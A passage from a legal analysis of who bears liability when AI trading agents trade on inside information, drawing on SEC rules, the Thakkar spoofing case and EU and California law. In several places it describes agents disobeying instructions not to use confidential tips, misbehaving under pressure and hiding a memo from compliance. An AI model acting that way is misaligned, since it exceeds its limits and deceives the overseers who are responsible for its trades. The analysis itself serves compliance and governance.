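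These disputes can start early, as they did in the copyright case against OpenAI. In *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it was due to delete, after the publishers alleged that it had been deleting large amounts of data. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI was hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

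Even if the jury presumed that the missing trace was unfavorable, the SEC might not win Case 2, because the trace could show at most that the agent had used the memo. The deletion could be better evidence of what people knew. An employee who read the trace and then erased it presumably understood what it meant, and the SEC would try to show that they had understood it before the agent finished buying.

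### How the defense would use a trace

A trace can also help the firm. It might show that the agent had decided on the purchase from public filings before it opened the memo, or that it never opened the memo. Even a line such as "compliance must not find out about this", though it would count heavily against the agent, would be quite good evidence for the firm because it suggests that the humans did not know.

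The present hearsay rule gives the firm an odd advantage. If a human trader had emailed a colleague that the shares looked cheap on public figures, the firm would need a hearsay exception to offer that email as proof of the trader's reasons. It needs no exception for the same sentence in a trace, because no person wrote it. Bellin's proposal would remove that difference.

Each side would probably defend or attack the reliability of traces depending on whether the trace helps its case. The firm will stress that traces can be unfaithful if the trace cites the memo, and the SEC will make the same argument if it cites only public filings. Quoting one line out of hundreds is risky for either side, because under Rule 106 the other can require the jury to see any other part that fairness demands. The firm's task is easier in a criminal case, where reasonable doubt about why the agent traded may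 be enough for an acquittal.

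## Liability of the firm or person who runs the agent

The SEC may be able to use the logs in Case 2 to prove that the agent bought the shares because of the memo, but it still needs a legal rule that makes the firm liable. The firm might be liable because the trade was its own, because employers are responsible for their employees' wrongs, or because securities law penalizes those who control a violator. Courts and Congress developed these rules for human traders. Brokers and investment advisers also have a duty to guard inside information, and they can breach it even if nobody trades on the information.

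### The agent as the deployer's instrument

If a firm's ordinary trading program buys 10,000 shares, the firm has bought them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the common law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated. On this view, when an AI agent buys shares, the firm or person who deployed it has bought them.

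SEC chair Paul Atkins said in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, similarly told Adoni that anyone who gives an agent permission to trade is responsible "as though you did it yourself".

A deployer can be responsible for an agent's purchase without having committed fraud, because the SEC must also prove a breach of duty, awareness or use of the inside information, and scienter. Treating the agent as an instrument does not help the SEC prove scienter, because an instrument has no knowledge to attribute to the deployer. For example, a firm does not learn what a memo says merely because its scanner copied it.

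In Case 1 this makes no difference, because the employee knew about the bid and used the agent much as a trader might use a telephone. The firm may be directly liable too. Michael and colleagues write that a firm "does not automatically inherit every fact known by every employee", but that a court may sometimes attribute to it what employees knew and did within their responsibilities. In Cases 2 and 3, direct liability depends on whether someone at the firm was at least reckless. In Case 4 the purchase is clearly the customer's, so the SEC would focus on proving that the customer knew about the email or deliberately avoided reading it.

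### Respondeat superior

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself and took good precautions. Most appeals courts that have considered the question apply this doctrine to securities fraud, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990). Some lawyers have doubted those rulings since 1994, when the Supreme Court refused to let private plaintiffs sue for aiding and abetting under Section 10(b) because the statute does not mention aiding and abetting.

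The doctrine fits Case 1 well. The employee committed the wrong while working with the firm's trading agent, and the firm received the profit. A company rule against using deal documents would not by itself put the employee's conduct outside the scope of the job.

In Case 2 the only possible wrongdoer may be the AI agent. The word "agent" is misleading here, because a legal agent has to be a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Software is not a person and cannot legally consent. Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. That comment is influential but does not bind courts, and it describes the software of 2006.

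Several scholars would extend the doctrine to AI. Kolt cites Anat Lior, who applies respondeat superior to AI by analogy, and Mihailis Diamantis, who proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for algorithms. The argument applies easily to trading. If a human trader at the firm had found the memo and bought the shares, the firm would have been liable however careful it had been. The firm has even more control over the agent, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. The agent does the same job as the trader, so replacing the trader with software should not reduce the firm's liability.

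Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee has committed, which weakens the analogy to AI agents. If an AI system injures someone, a court can ask whether a human doing the same thing would have been careless. Securities fraud, however, requires the employee to have had scienter, so a court would have to decide both that software can be an employee and that it can intend to deceive. The doctrine also leaves human employees personally liable, and an AI agent lacks that incentive to obey the law.

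Kolt uses agency law mainly to understand what goes wrong when people delegate work. He warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This supports holding the deployer liable, because the deployer does respond to incentives, but a court would still need a way to find scienter.

### Whether a model's knowledge can become the firm's

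The SEC could argue more narrowly that the firm knew whatever its agent had read. Under a rule called imputation, agency law normally treats a principal as knowing a fact if its agent knows it and the fact is material to the agent's work.

One reason to impute an agent's knowledge to its principal is that agents have a duty to report what they learn. An AI agent has no duties, although a firm can program it to send reports. Another reason is that a principal should not be able to stay ignorant by having others do its reading. This second reason applies fully to Case 2 and is the best argument for imputing knowledge of the memo to the firm.

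The firm would reply that imputation, like respondeat superior, requires an agent who is a person. The SEC might then argue that the firm had notice of the memo because it was in the firm's own files, as courts sometimes treat a company as having notice of its records. That argument would be too broad, because the firm would have known about the memo from the day someone saved it to the drive, whether or not any agent had opened it. Access alone was not enough in *Rorech* or *Panuwat*.

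The agent might also have concealed the memo from its supervisors. Agency law has an exception for agents who act against their principal's interests, but the exception would probably not help the firm, because the agent made the purchase for the firm's benefit.

Imputing the agent's knowledge to the firm could decide Case 2 in New York, where knowing possession of the information is enough to link it to the trade. A firm that knew of a confidential bid when it bought the target's shares would have difficulty denying scienter. A court would probably be cautious about imputation for this reason, since it would make a firm liable for fraud when no one who worked there knew of the bid. Appeals courts disagree about how to combine employees' knowledge to establish corporate scienter, but even the flexible courts start from what human beings know.

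The SEC would also struggle to argue both that the agent is an instrument and that it is more like an employee. If the agent is an instrument, the purchase is the firm's, but there is no knowledge to impute to the firm. An employee-like agent's knowledge might pass to the firm, but the court would have to treat software as a person for that purpose.

### Controlling persons under Sections 20(a) and 21A

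Under two sections of the Exchange Act, a firm or person can be liable for someone else's violation without being their employer. Section 20(a), part of the U.S. Code's *Liability of controlling persons and persons who aid and abet violations*, covers anyone who directly or indirectly controls "any person liable" under the Act. The controlling person is liable to the same extent as the violator, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation.

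Courts apply the section differently. In the Second Circuit, the SEC or a private plaintiff must show that the controlling person was in some meaningful sense a culpable participant. In the Ninth Circuit, the controlling person must prove good faith. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *18.11 Securities—Good Faith Defense to Controlling Person Liability*, they can do so only by showing that they "maintained and enforced a reasonable and proper system of supervision and internal control".

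Section 21A is specific to insider trading. As set out in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties for insider trading*, it lets the SEC seek a penalty from a person who controlled the violator at the time of the violation. The SEC must establish one of two things:

1. The controlling person knew that the violator was likely to commit the violation, or recklessly disregarded that fact, and failed to take appropriate steps to prevent it.
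2. The controlling person knowingly or recklessly failed to establish, maintain or enforce the policies on inside information that brokers and advisers must have, and this failure substantially contributed to the violation or permitted it.

The second condition closely fits Case 2. A firm that knew its agent could search deal documents, and had no policy to prevent it, might well have been reckless about its policies, and the open drive permitted the trade.

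Section 20(a) and Section 21A both require a human or corporate violator, so neither applies if only a model acted. A firm controls its agent more completely than it could control any employee, but the agent is not "any person liable" under Section 20(a) or a "controlled person" under Section 21A. Congress had human subordinates in mind when it added Section 21A in 1988. The text kept by the SEC Historical Society has the heading "Civil penalties of controlling persons for illegal insider trading by controlled persons".

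Other provisions have the same gap. The SEC can penalize someone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation, but only if "another person" commits it. It can also penalize a failure to supervise, again only if the supervised person broke the law.

If the SEC found a human violator in Case 2, such as an engineer who connected the drive expecting the agent to trade on what it found, that person would be the controlled person and the firm the controlling person. In Case 3, the SEC would need to find a similar violator among the people who chose the training data. In Case 4, the customer controls only software, so neither section applies.

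The SEC can't use Sections 20(a) and 21A to hold a firm liable as the controller of its AI model. But if a court held the firm itself directly liable, the firm would be the violator, and the SEC could use these sections to pursue the executives who controlled it.

### What a $120,000 profit could cost

Section 21A allows a penalty against a controlling person of up to $1 million or three times the profit, whichever is greater, so even a small trade can be very expensive for a firm. The SEC adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, and its *Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustments* puts it at $2,626,135. The SEC made no adjustment for 2026, so that figure still applies.

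| Remedy | Who pays | Maximum on a $120,000 profit |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement | Usually whoever received the illegal profit | $120,000, plus interest |
| Penalty for committing the violation | The violator | $360,000 |
| Penalty for controlling the violator | The controlling person | $2,626,135 |
| Damages to investors who traded at the same time | The violator and anyone liable under Section 20(a) | $120,000, less any disgorgement |

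The controlling person's maximum is more than seven times the violator's. Three times the profit exceeds $2,626,135 only when the profit is above about $875,000. In Case 1, the firm could therefore face a much larger penalty for controlling the employee than for committing the violation. The SEC would have to prove, however, that the firm knew of the danger or was reckless. The judge sets the amount, up to these maximums, according to the circumstances.

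The profit used to set the maximum penalty may differ from what the agent made, because Section 21A measures profit by the market price a reasonable period after the news becomes public. If the shares had settled at $51, the profit would be $110,000 and the violator's maximum penalty would be $330,000, even though the agent sold at $52.

The damages in the last row come from Section 20A of the Exchange Act, which lets a shareholder who sold at about the time the agent bought sue the violator. Together, these shareholders can recover no more than the profit minus whatever the violator has to disgorge in an SEC case. If the SEC recovers the full $120,000, the shareholders get no damages under Section 20A.

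Congress also limited respondeat superior in Sections 20A and 21A, which both provide that nobody is liable "solely by reason of employing" a violator. Even if a court accepted that an AI agent was an employee, the SEC could not use that relationship alone to seek the penalty of up to $360,000, though it might still recover the profit.

Courts can order an innocent person to give up money that came from someone else's violation. In Case 1, the firm might have to return the $120,000 even if it did nothing wrong. This power is of little use without a violation. If the customer in Case 4 did not commit fraud, nobody else did, and the SEC would probably have no claim to the profit. The customer's employer might have a better claim, because a claim for misuse of its confidential information does not always require fraud.

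### Sections 15(g) and 204A

In Case 2, the SEC may find it easier to charge the firm with failing to guard against the misuse of inside information than with insider trading. Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act requires registered brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent that misuse. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act imposes the same duty on investment advisers. The SEC doesn't have to prove scienter or even that anyone traded. Michael and colleagues think these rules may pose a more direct risk to firms using AI than a traditional insider-trading claim.

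If the firm is a broker or an adviser, the SEC would ask whether its policies covered AI agents and whether it enforced them. A policy that restricted what employees could open but let an agent search every folder would be hard to defend. In Case 3, the SEC would ask who checked the training data for deal documents. In Case 1, the firm might have a good defense, since even a reasonable policy can fail to stop a determined employee. The customer in Case 4 has no duty to have and enforce such policies, and a company that trades only its own money may not have that duty either.

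The firm in Case 2 could argue that it had no duty to prevent the purchase. Its policies only have to prevent misuse "in violation of" the securities laws, by the firm or people associated with it, and a purchase that nobody intended may not be a violation. The SEC could answer that the open drive also made it possible for employees to misuse the memo, which would certainly have been a violation.

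Courts have said little about these provisions. In September 2023 the SEC sued Virtu Americas, a broker that carried out orders for large institutions while also trading for itself, and its parent company. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), from January 2018 to April 2019 the broker allegedly failed to block its own traders' access to customers' orders, which it stored in a main database and a backup. The records included customers' names, the securities, whether each customer was buying or selling, and the price and volume. Gesmer Updegrove adds that employees could reach the records through a shared login, although the company had publicly claimed to have strict barriers against it.

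The case settled, and on December 2, 2025, the court entered a judgment that barred Virtu Americas from violating Section 15(g) and ordered it to pay $2.5 million. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC agreed to dismiss its other claims, including all those against the parent. The dismissed claims included fraud, according to the National Law Review. It also reported that lawyers for both sides had told the judge they knew of no cases on point about Section 15(g).

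Gesmer Updegrove expects early AI cases to resemble Case 2, with the SEC pursuing firms that fail to protect inside information, document their training data poorly or lack the controls they advertise. The comparison is good because a deal folder open to a trading agent is much like a customer database open to traders. But the settlement in Case 2 binds only the parties and doesn't establish what policies a firm must have for AI.

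The general penalties for this kind of breach are lower than Section 21A's. For a firm that was neither fraudulent nor reckless, the SEC's table lists a maximum per violation under the Exchange Act of $118,225 or the firm's gain from the violation, whichever is greater. In Case 2, the maximum would be the $120,000 profit. The highest tier, for reckless or fraudulent breaches with serious consequences, is $1,182,251 per violation. Virtu's penalty was larger than that, although no insider trade was proven in its case.

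### FINRA's supervision rules and the market access rule

FINRA rules also require brokers to supervise their business and to review trades in their own and their employees' accounts for signs of insider trading. If the firm in Case 2 is a broker, that review should cover the agent's orders and catch a $400,000 purchase of a company's shares shortly before a bid described in the firm's own files. Most hedge funds are not FINRA members, so these rules would not apply to them.

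FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the existing rules are technology-neutral and that firms remain responsible for compliance when they use generative AI. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes that some members are exploring "trade execution agents", which devise strategies and place orders with varying levels of human oversight. He notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit. An agent may need a technical barrier to keep it out of a folder of takeover documents that a new employee at an investment firm might know, without being told, is off limits.

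The SEC's market access rule, which has its own chapter in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), requires a broker with direct access to the market to check its own and its customers' orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed credit limits, appear to be mistakes, or involve securities that the customer may not trade.

That last check could have stopped the purchase in Case 2 if the firm had put the target on a restricted list and the broker's system had used it. Otherwise the order would probably have passed. In Case 4 the broker had no reason to restrict the shares, because it had never seen the email.

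### Why instructions to the model are not enough

An instruction like the one in Case 2 is worth giving, but it relies on the model to recognize a secret and then ignore it. The memo may have no label. Even if the agent recognizes the secret, it may still use it, as models in experiments have traded on tips they were told not to use. An agent that obeys has still read the memo, so it can be difficult to show that the memo didn't influence a later purchase.

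An agent that rarely disobeys an instruction not to trade on inside information may still do so at least once in a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent trades on 1% of the deal memos it finds. If it finds 200 memos in a year and each case is independent, the chance of at least one forbidden trade is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A firm that relied on the instruction alone would probably have to explain a violation, or at least a trade that looked like one, within a year.

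Limits on access work better because they apply before the model reads anything. Besides separating data and limiting which models can reach it, Michael and colleagues suggest that firms:

- encrypt restricted data separately;
- require approval before a model uses sensitive information for research or trading;
- record where each restricted dataset came from, when it arrived and which securities it affects.

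They also point out a gap that a firm could easily miss. A bank may keep its merger documents away from the research department's model, but a researcher who can question the merger department's model can get the same information from it. Manabat suggests separate software licenses for different teams and regular audits to check whether the barriers are working.

Manabat would also require a human to approve every action that an AI system selects, if necessary by cutting the system off from live trading. That would prevent the purchase in Case 2 only if the approver knew, or could find out, why the agent wanted the shares. The system would also no longer be a trading agent. Adoni reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, and that regulators there are considering kill switches and circuit breakers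 instead. Those are designed for sudden market disruption, so a quiet purchase of 10,000 shares would be unlikely to trigger one.

A firm can also control the pressure it puts on an agent. Because the agents in the laboratory studies misbehaved under pressure, Manabat recommends giving employees guidance on how to write prompts. A portfolio manager who tells an agent that the fund will close unless it finds a profitable trade this week may make a forbidden trade more likely.

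A written policy can also help the SEC. Manabat notes that a policy on AI could be evidence of a duty, as Medivation's insider-trading policy was in *Panuwat*. A firm that promises to audit its agent every month and stops after two months has given the SEC evidence that it failed to enforce its policy. A firm therefore has reason to promise only what it will do, but having no policy would be worse, since Sections 15(g) and 204A require one.

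There is no agreed standard yet for how much of this a firm must do. Michael and colleagues expect courts to look at what other firms do, and those practices are still forming. They stress that a firm's precautions can be reasonable without being perfect, so a firm that had separated its deal files and tested the barriers could have a good defense even if one memo got through.

### Brokers' terms and the customer in Case 4

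Employers can partly control situations like Case 4 by blocking outside software from work mailboxes, but many may not know that they need to. Manabat cites a survey in which 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools.

Brokers put the responsibility on the customer. A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. Under the risk disclosures that LexBlog describes, the customer accepts "all risk for trades executed by AI agents", and an order placed by an agent counts as the customer's own investment decision. The lawyers writing on LexBlog think this wording suggests that the customer is responsible even for civil, regulatory or criminal violations by the AI.

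Such terms may well decide whether the broker or the customer bears a trading loss. Gerber thinks a customer is very unlikely to succeed in having an agent's trades declared invalid. But the SEC and the Justice Department are not parties to the contract, and a private agreement cannot determine who committed a crime. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act also voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act. A broker that breached the market access rule could not use the customer's promise to take all the risk as a defense.

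The terms also do not make the customer guilty of fraud. The customer's agreement to treat the purchase as their own decision supports the view that they are "the person making the purchase" under Rule 10b5-1, but it does not show that they had read the email. The warnings that agents can behave unexpectedly might count slightly against the customer, but they are much too general to give notice that the agent will find a takeover bid in the customer's mailbox and trade on it.

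The broker probably has no liability in Case 4 either. It did not know about the bid and had no access to the mailbox, and Section 15(g) concerns misuse by the broker and its staff, not by customers. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects responsibility to depend on capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a broker that could see an agent's data sources would bear more responsibility than one that receives only the order. Aristidou also warns that "the AI did it" is no defense to inadequate surveillance, so a broker could not ignore a customer whose agent repeatedly bought shares just before takeover bids.

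### The House letter and the SEC's response

In a letter to Atkins on June 23, 2026, Foster, Sherman and five colleagues, all Democrats, asked about this division of responsibility. They noted that brokers, in their disclosures, disclaim any role in controlling, supervising or auditing customers' agents. Their 13 questions included whether a customer using an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its duties, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked what guardrails the SEC required, such as limits on order size, and whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress. None of the questions mentioned insider trading by name.

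If the company in Case 4 had to register as an adviser, Section 204A would require it to have policies to prevent the misuse of inside information. At present, nobody between the mailbox and the market may have that duty. The SEC has shown little interest in new rules of this kind. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, and the letter later urged it to return to those issues.

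The members asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports finding no public reply by August 13. It notes that such a letter is a request, not a subpoena, that its signers belonged to the minority party, and that agencies often answer such letters late, privately or not at all.

It also points out that the principle in Atkins's May speech, that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy, is hard to apply when it is unclear who deployed the tool. For example, a broker may provide the account, another company may supply the model, and the customer may connect the two. Robinhood looks more like the deployer of its newer in-app agents. Even so, the principle would make it answerable mainly for its controls and disclosures. To hold Robinhood liable for insider trading by one of those agents, the SEC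 would still have to show that someone at the firm had scienter.

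## Liability of the model's developer

The firm in Case 2 decided what its agent could search, but it may have bought the trading software from one company and rented the model from another. Either company might have been able to design the agent to refuse the trade. Their exposure depends largely on how close they were to the trading:

- **A firm that builds its own agent** is both developer and deployer, so all the rules for deployers apply to it. The firm in Case 3, which put its own deal documents into the training data, may be in this position.
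- **A vendor of trading software** knows that customers will use its product to buy and sell securities, and may adapt it to what a particular customer wants.
- **The maker of a general-purpose model** supplies the same model to people who trade shares and people who write essays. It usually doesn't know which documents a customer's agent will read.

Vendors and model makers normally have no financial interest in the trade. The SEC would therefore have to show that they helped someone else commit fraud or committed fraud themselves. Private parties would probably have to sue for negligence or a defective product.

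### Aiding and abetting under Section 20(e)

Section 20(e) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC sue anyone who "knowingly or recklessly provides substantial assistance to another person" in violating the Act. The helper is liable to the same extent as the violator. The SEC must prove that another person committed a violation, that the helper knew of it or was reckless, and that the help was substantial. In *SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012), the Second Circuit explained that substantial assistance means taking part in the wrongdoing with the aim of making it succeed.

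Investors cannot sue under Section 20(e). In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), bond buyers sued a bank that had delayed an independent review of the value of the land backing their bonds. The Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot sue for aiding and abetting under Section 10(b). Congress gave the SEC that power through Section 20(e) in 1995 and extended it to cover people who help recklessly in 2010, but has never given it to investors.

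In Case 1 the employee is a violator, so an engineer who knowingly helped load the memo into the agent could be liable for aiding and abetting. The company that made the model would not be, because it knew nothing about the memo. In Cases 2 and 4 there may be no violator to assist.

Oddly, this makes a vendor safer when its customers know less about what their agents read. Suppose a vendor's own tests show that its agent buys shares after reading deal memos, and the vendor sells the agent without a warning. The vendor may well have been reckless. But if its customer was only careless, the customer committed no fraud, so there was no fraud for the vendor to aid.

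### The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar

The best-known attempt to hold a programmer responsible for a customer's trades was the spoofing case against Jitesh Thakkar, president of Edge Financial Technologies, an Illinois company. His customer, Navinder Sarao, was a trader in London who placed large orders for stock-index futures that he meant to cancel, in order to move the price, and smaller genuine orders on the other side of the market. Sarao risked having a large order filled before he could cancel it, so he asked Edge for a program that would make this less likely.

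The exchange filled orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, and moved an order to the back of the queue if the trader increased its size. Edge's program used this rule. When enough new orders had arrived behind Sarao's, it cut his order by one contract and then raised it by one, which sent it to the back. If another trader filled any part of the order, the program immediately canceled the rest.

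Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. The case was the first in which the department had prosecuted anyone other than a trader for a spoofing crime, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). Prosecutors alleged that Sarao had used the program in more than 1,000 spoofed transactions, costing other traders about $10 million. Sarao had paid Edge about $24,000 for the program.

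Sarao testified for the government that he was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realize what the program was for. But he admitted that they had never agreed to spoof the market or discussed a particular trade, and that he alone had decided when to use the function. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial for lack of evidence of an agreement. On the other counts, prosecutors had to show that Thakkar had substantially helped the spoofing and at least had reason to realize what Sarao was doing with the program. Thakkar argued that he was not a trader, had passed Sarao's specifications to his programmers, and had received no share of the profits.

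The jury split 10–2 in Thakkar's favor, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had also sued Thakkar and Edge. *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020) reports that the agency agreed to drop its claims against him permanently. It settled with Edge. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) that Edge built the function knowing what Sarao planned to do. Its employees had exchanged many emails with him and watched him place simulated orders while he explained what he wanted. They wrote in the specification that he "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders,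 meaning that he didn't want anyone to fill them.

Edge neither admitted nor denied the findings. It gave up its $24,200 fee, paid a penalty of $48,400, and accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in those markets. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) calls the matter a "case of first impression", meaning no court had dealt with the question before.

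### Selling a tool that has lawful uses

Neither result is much of a precedent, because the hung jury reached no verdict and the settlement binds only the parties. But the evidence against Edge shows what the SEC would look for in a vendor's files. Edge built an unusual feature for one customer after long discussions of how he would use it. The order permanently bars Edge from selling that feature but let it sell its other software as it closed down.

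A vendor that sells every customer the same agent has had no such discussions. It would be at greater risk if its engineers built an agent, at a fund's request, that could search the deal folders of the fund's bankers before each trade. In the Bloomberg Law article *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, lawyers at Thompson Hine advised companies that provide technical services to traders to prepare to defend themselves, even though the programmer's prosecution had failed.

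Engineers who know about a fraud have less protection. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the CFTC used fraud and aiding-and-abetting claims against Nishad Singh, the former head of engineering at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, although he was not a trader. The case ended in April 2026. The CFTC did not seek a civil penalty because Singh had cooperated.

The maker of a general-purpose model is less directly involved in the trade than Edge was. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the public services that they knew terrorists also used. In 2025 it rejected similar claims by Mexico against American gun makers. Both cases arose under other statutes, and Section 20(e) also covers recklessness, so the SEC might succeed with weaker evidence of knowledge. Still, a model maker that knows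 only that some customers will misuse its model is probably not aiding any of them.

Mukherjee and Chang expect developers to also rely on a 1984 copyright decision in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. Securities law has no such rule, but the comparison would appeal to a judge considering a model that millions of people use for ordinary work.

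These arguments are much weaker once the developer knows that a particular customer is misusing the model. Suppose the developer's misuse monitoring flags an account whose owner is telling an agent to find leaked merger documents and trade on them. If an employee reads the alert and leaves the account open, the SEC could point to a specific fraud that the developer knew about and continued to assist.

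### Janus and Lorenzo

Two Supreme Court decisions determine when someone with a background role in a fraud is a violator in their own right. This matters for the developer if there is no customer whose violation it could have aided.

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued a mutual-fund adviser that had allegedly helped write prospectuses containing misleading statements. The Court held that under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, only the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement makes it. The adviser had not made these statements, because the fund, a separate legal entity, had issued them.

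In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors text that his boss had supplied. The text said a company had $10 million in assets, which Lorenzo knew was false. Under *Janus*, he had not "made" the statements. The Court still held him liable because knowingly sending out falsehoods to defraud investors violates the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

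*Janus* is mainly relevant to what the agent and its developer write, because an agent that only buys shares makes no statement. If an agent tells a fund's investors that it chose the shares from public data, the developer probably did not make that statement, since it had no authority over whether or how the fund sent it. The developer makes the claims in its own advertising. A listed developer that told its shareholders its agent never traded on confidential information, when its tests showed otherwise, could be liable to those shareholders for misleading them.

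*Lorenzo* could help the SEC more, because it allows a case against the developer even when no one else has committed a violation. Suppose a vendor secretly designs an agent to log in to executives' mailboxes with stolen passwords, and sells it to customers who think it reads only the news. The customers are innocent, so the vendor has not aided a fraud by any of them, but the SEC could argue that the vendor ran a fraudulent scheme itself. The SEC would still have to prove scienter, so a vendor whose agent unexpectedly started reading mailboxes would have a good defense.

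### Negligence and purely financial losses

A plaintiff who sues the developer for negligence has to prove carelessness rather than scienter. But the plaintiff must also have suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers, and insider trading rarely causes such harm.

Case 2 has three possible plaintiffs. The shareholders who sold to the agent at $40 missed a gain of $12 a share, but they had already decided to sell and would probably have sold to someone else at about the same price. The bidder could lose money if the agent's buying raised the target's share price. If it had to offer an extra 10 cents for each of 50 million shares, the takeover would cost it $5 million more. The firm might have to pay a penalty and legal fees.

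The losses caused by an AI agent's insider trading are purely financial. American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for such losses unless they result from an injury or damage to property. One reason is that financial losses spread so widely that liability would have no clear limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak forced thousands of residents to move away. The exceptions mostly cover people whom a transaction was specifically meant to affect, and shareholders trading anonymously on an exchange would struggle to qualify.

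The firm also has a contract with its vendor or model maker, and courts usually rely on the contract between a buyer and a seller to settle who bears a financial loss. Developers commonly limit their liability in their terms. If the firm had itself committed fraud, a court would be especially reluctant to let it pass the penalty on to a supplier.

Product liability has the same limit. It can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, and lawyers are increasingly using it against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes strict-liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. Florida's attorney general made a strict-liability claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Hilbert notes that at least one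 court has treated an entire chatbot as a product. But that case arose from a teenager's suicide, a kind of harm that product liability has always covered, unlike a missed gain on a share sale.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

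None of this would help someone who lost money because of an AI agent's insider trading. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for:

1. death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
2. damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
3. the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

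According to a recital, purely financial loss does not by itself lead to liability. The bidder in Case 2 is therefore excluded both because it is a company and because its loss is purely financial.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have been more useful. It would have helped people sue over AI for any type of damage covered by national fault rules. Claimants would have had access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. National law therefore decides whether a shareholder can sue a careless developer over a financial loss.

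### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot raise the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers everyone from the maker of a general-purpose model to the firm that runs the agent.

The law creates no new right to sue. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame. If the bidder in Case 2 sued the vendor for negligence in California, the vendor could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that it had no way of knowing what was on the firm's drive and that the bidder's loss was purely financial.

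AB 316 does not help the SEC either, because a state law cannot change what the SEC must prove under a federal statute. A developer that denies scienter is also making a different argument from the one AB 316 bars. It claims that its employees did not know about the trade, which could be true however much control they had over the agent.

### Fletcher and Le's case for focusing on developers

Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, argue that regulators should hold the particular people who develop, test and deploy financial AI responsible for it. They start from an existing FINRA rule, under which an employee of a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares must register as a securities trader, which involves passing an exam. Fletcher and Le would also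 make that person ultimately responsible for the algorithm's failings, "without the need for deliberate misconduct". They expect this to make developers check their work more carefully.

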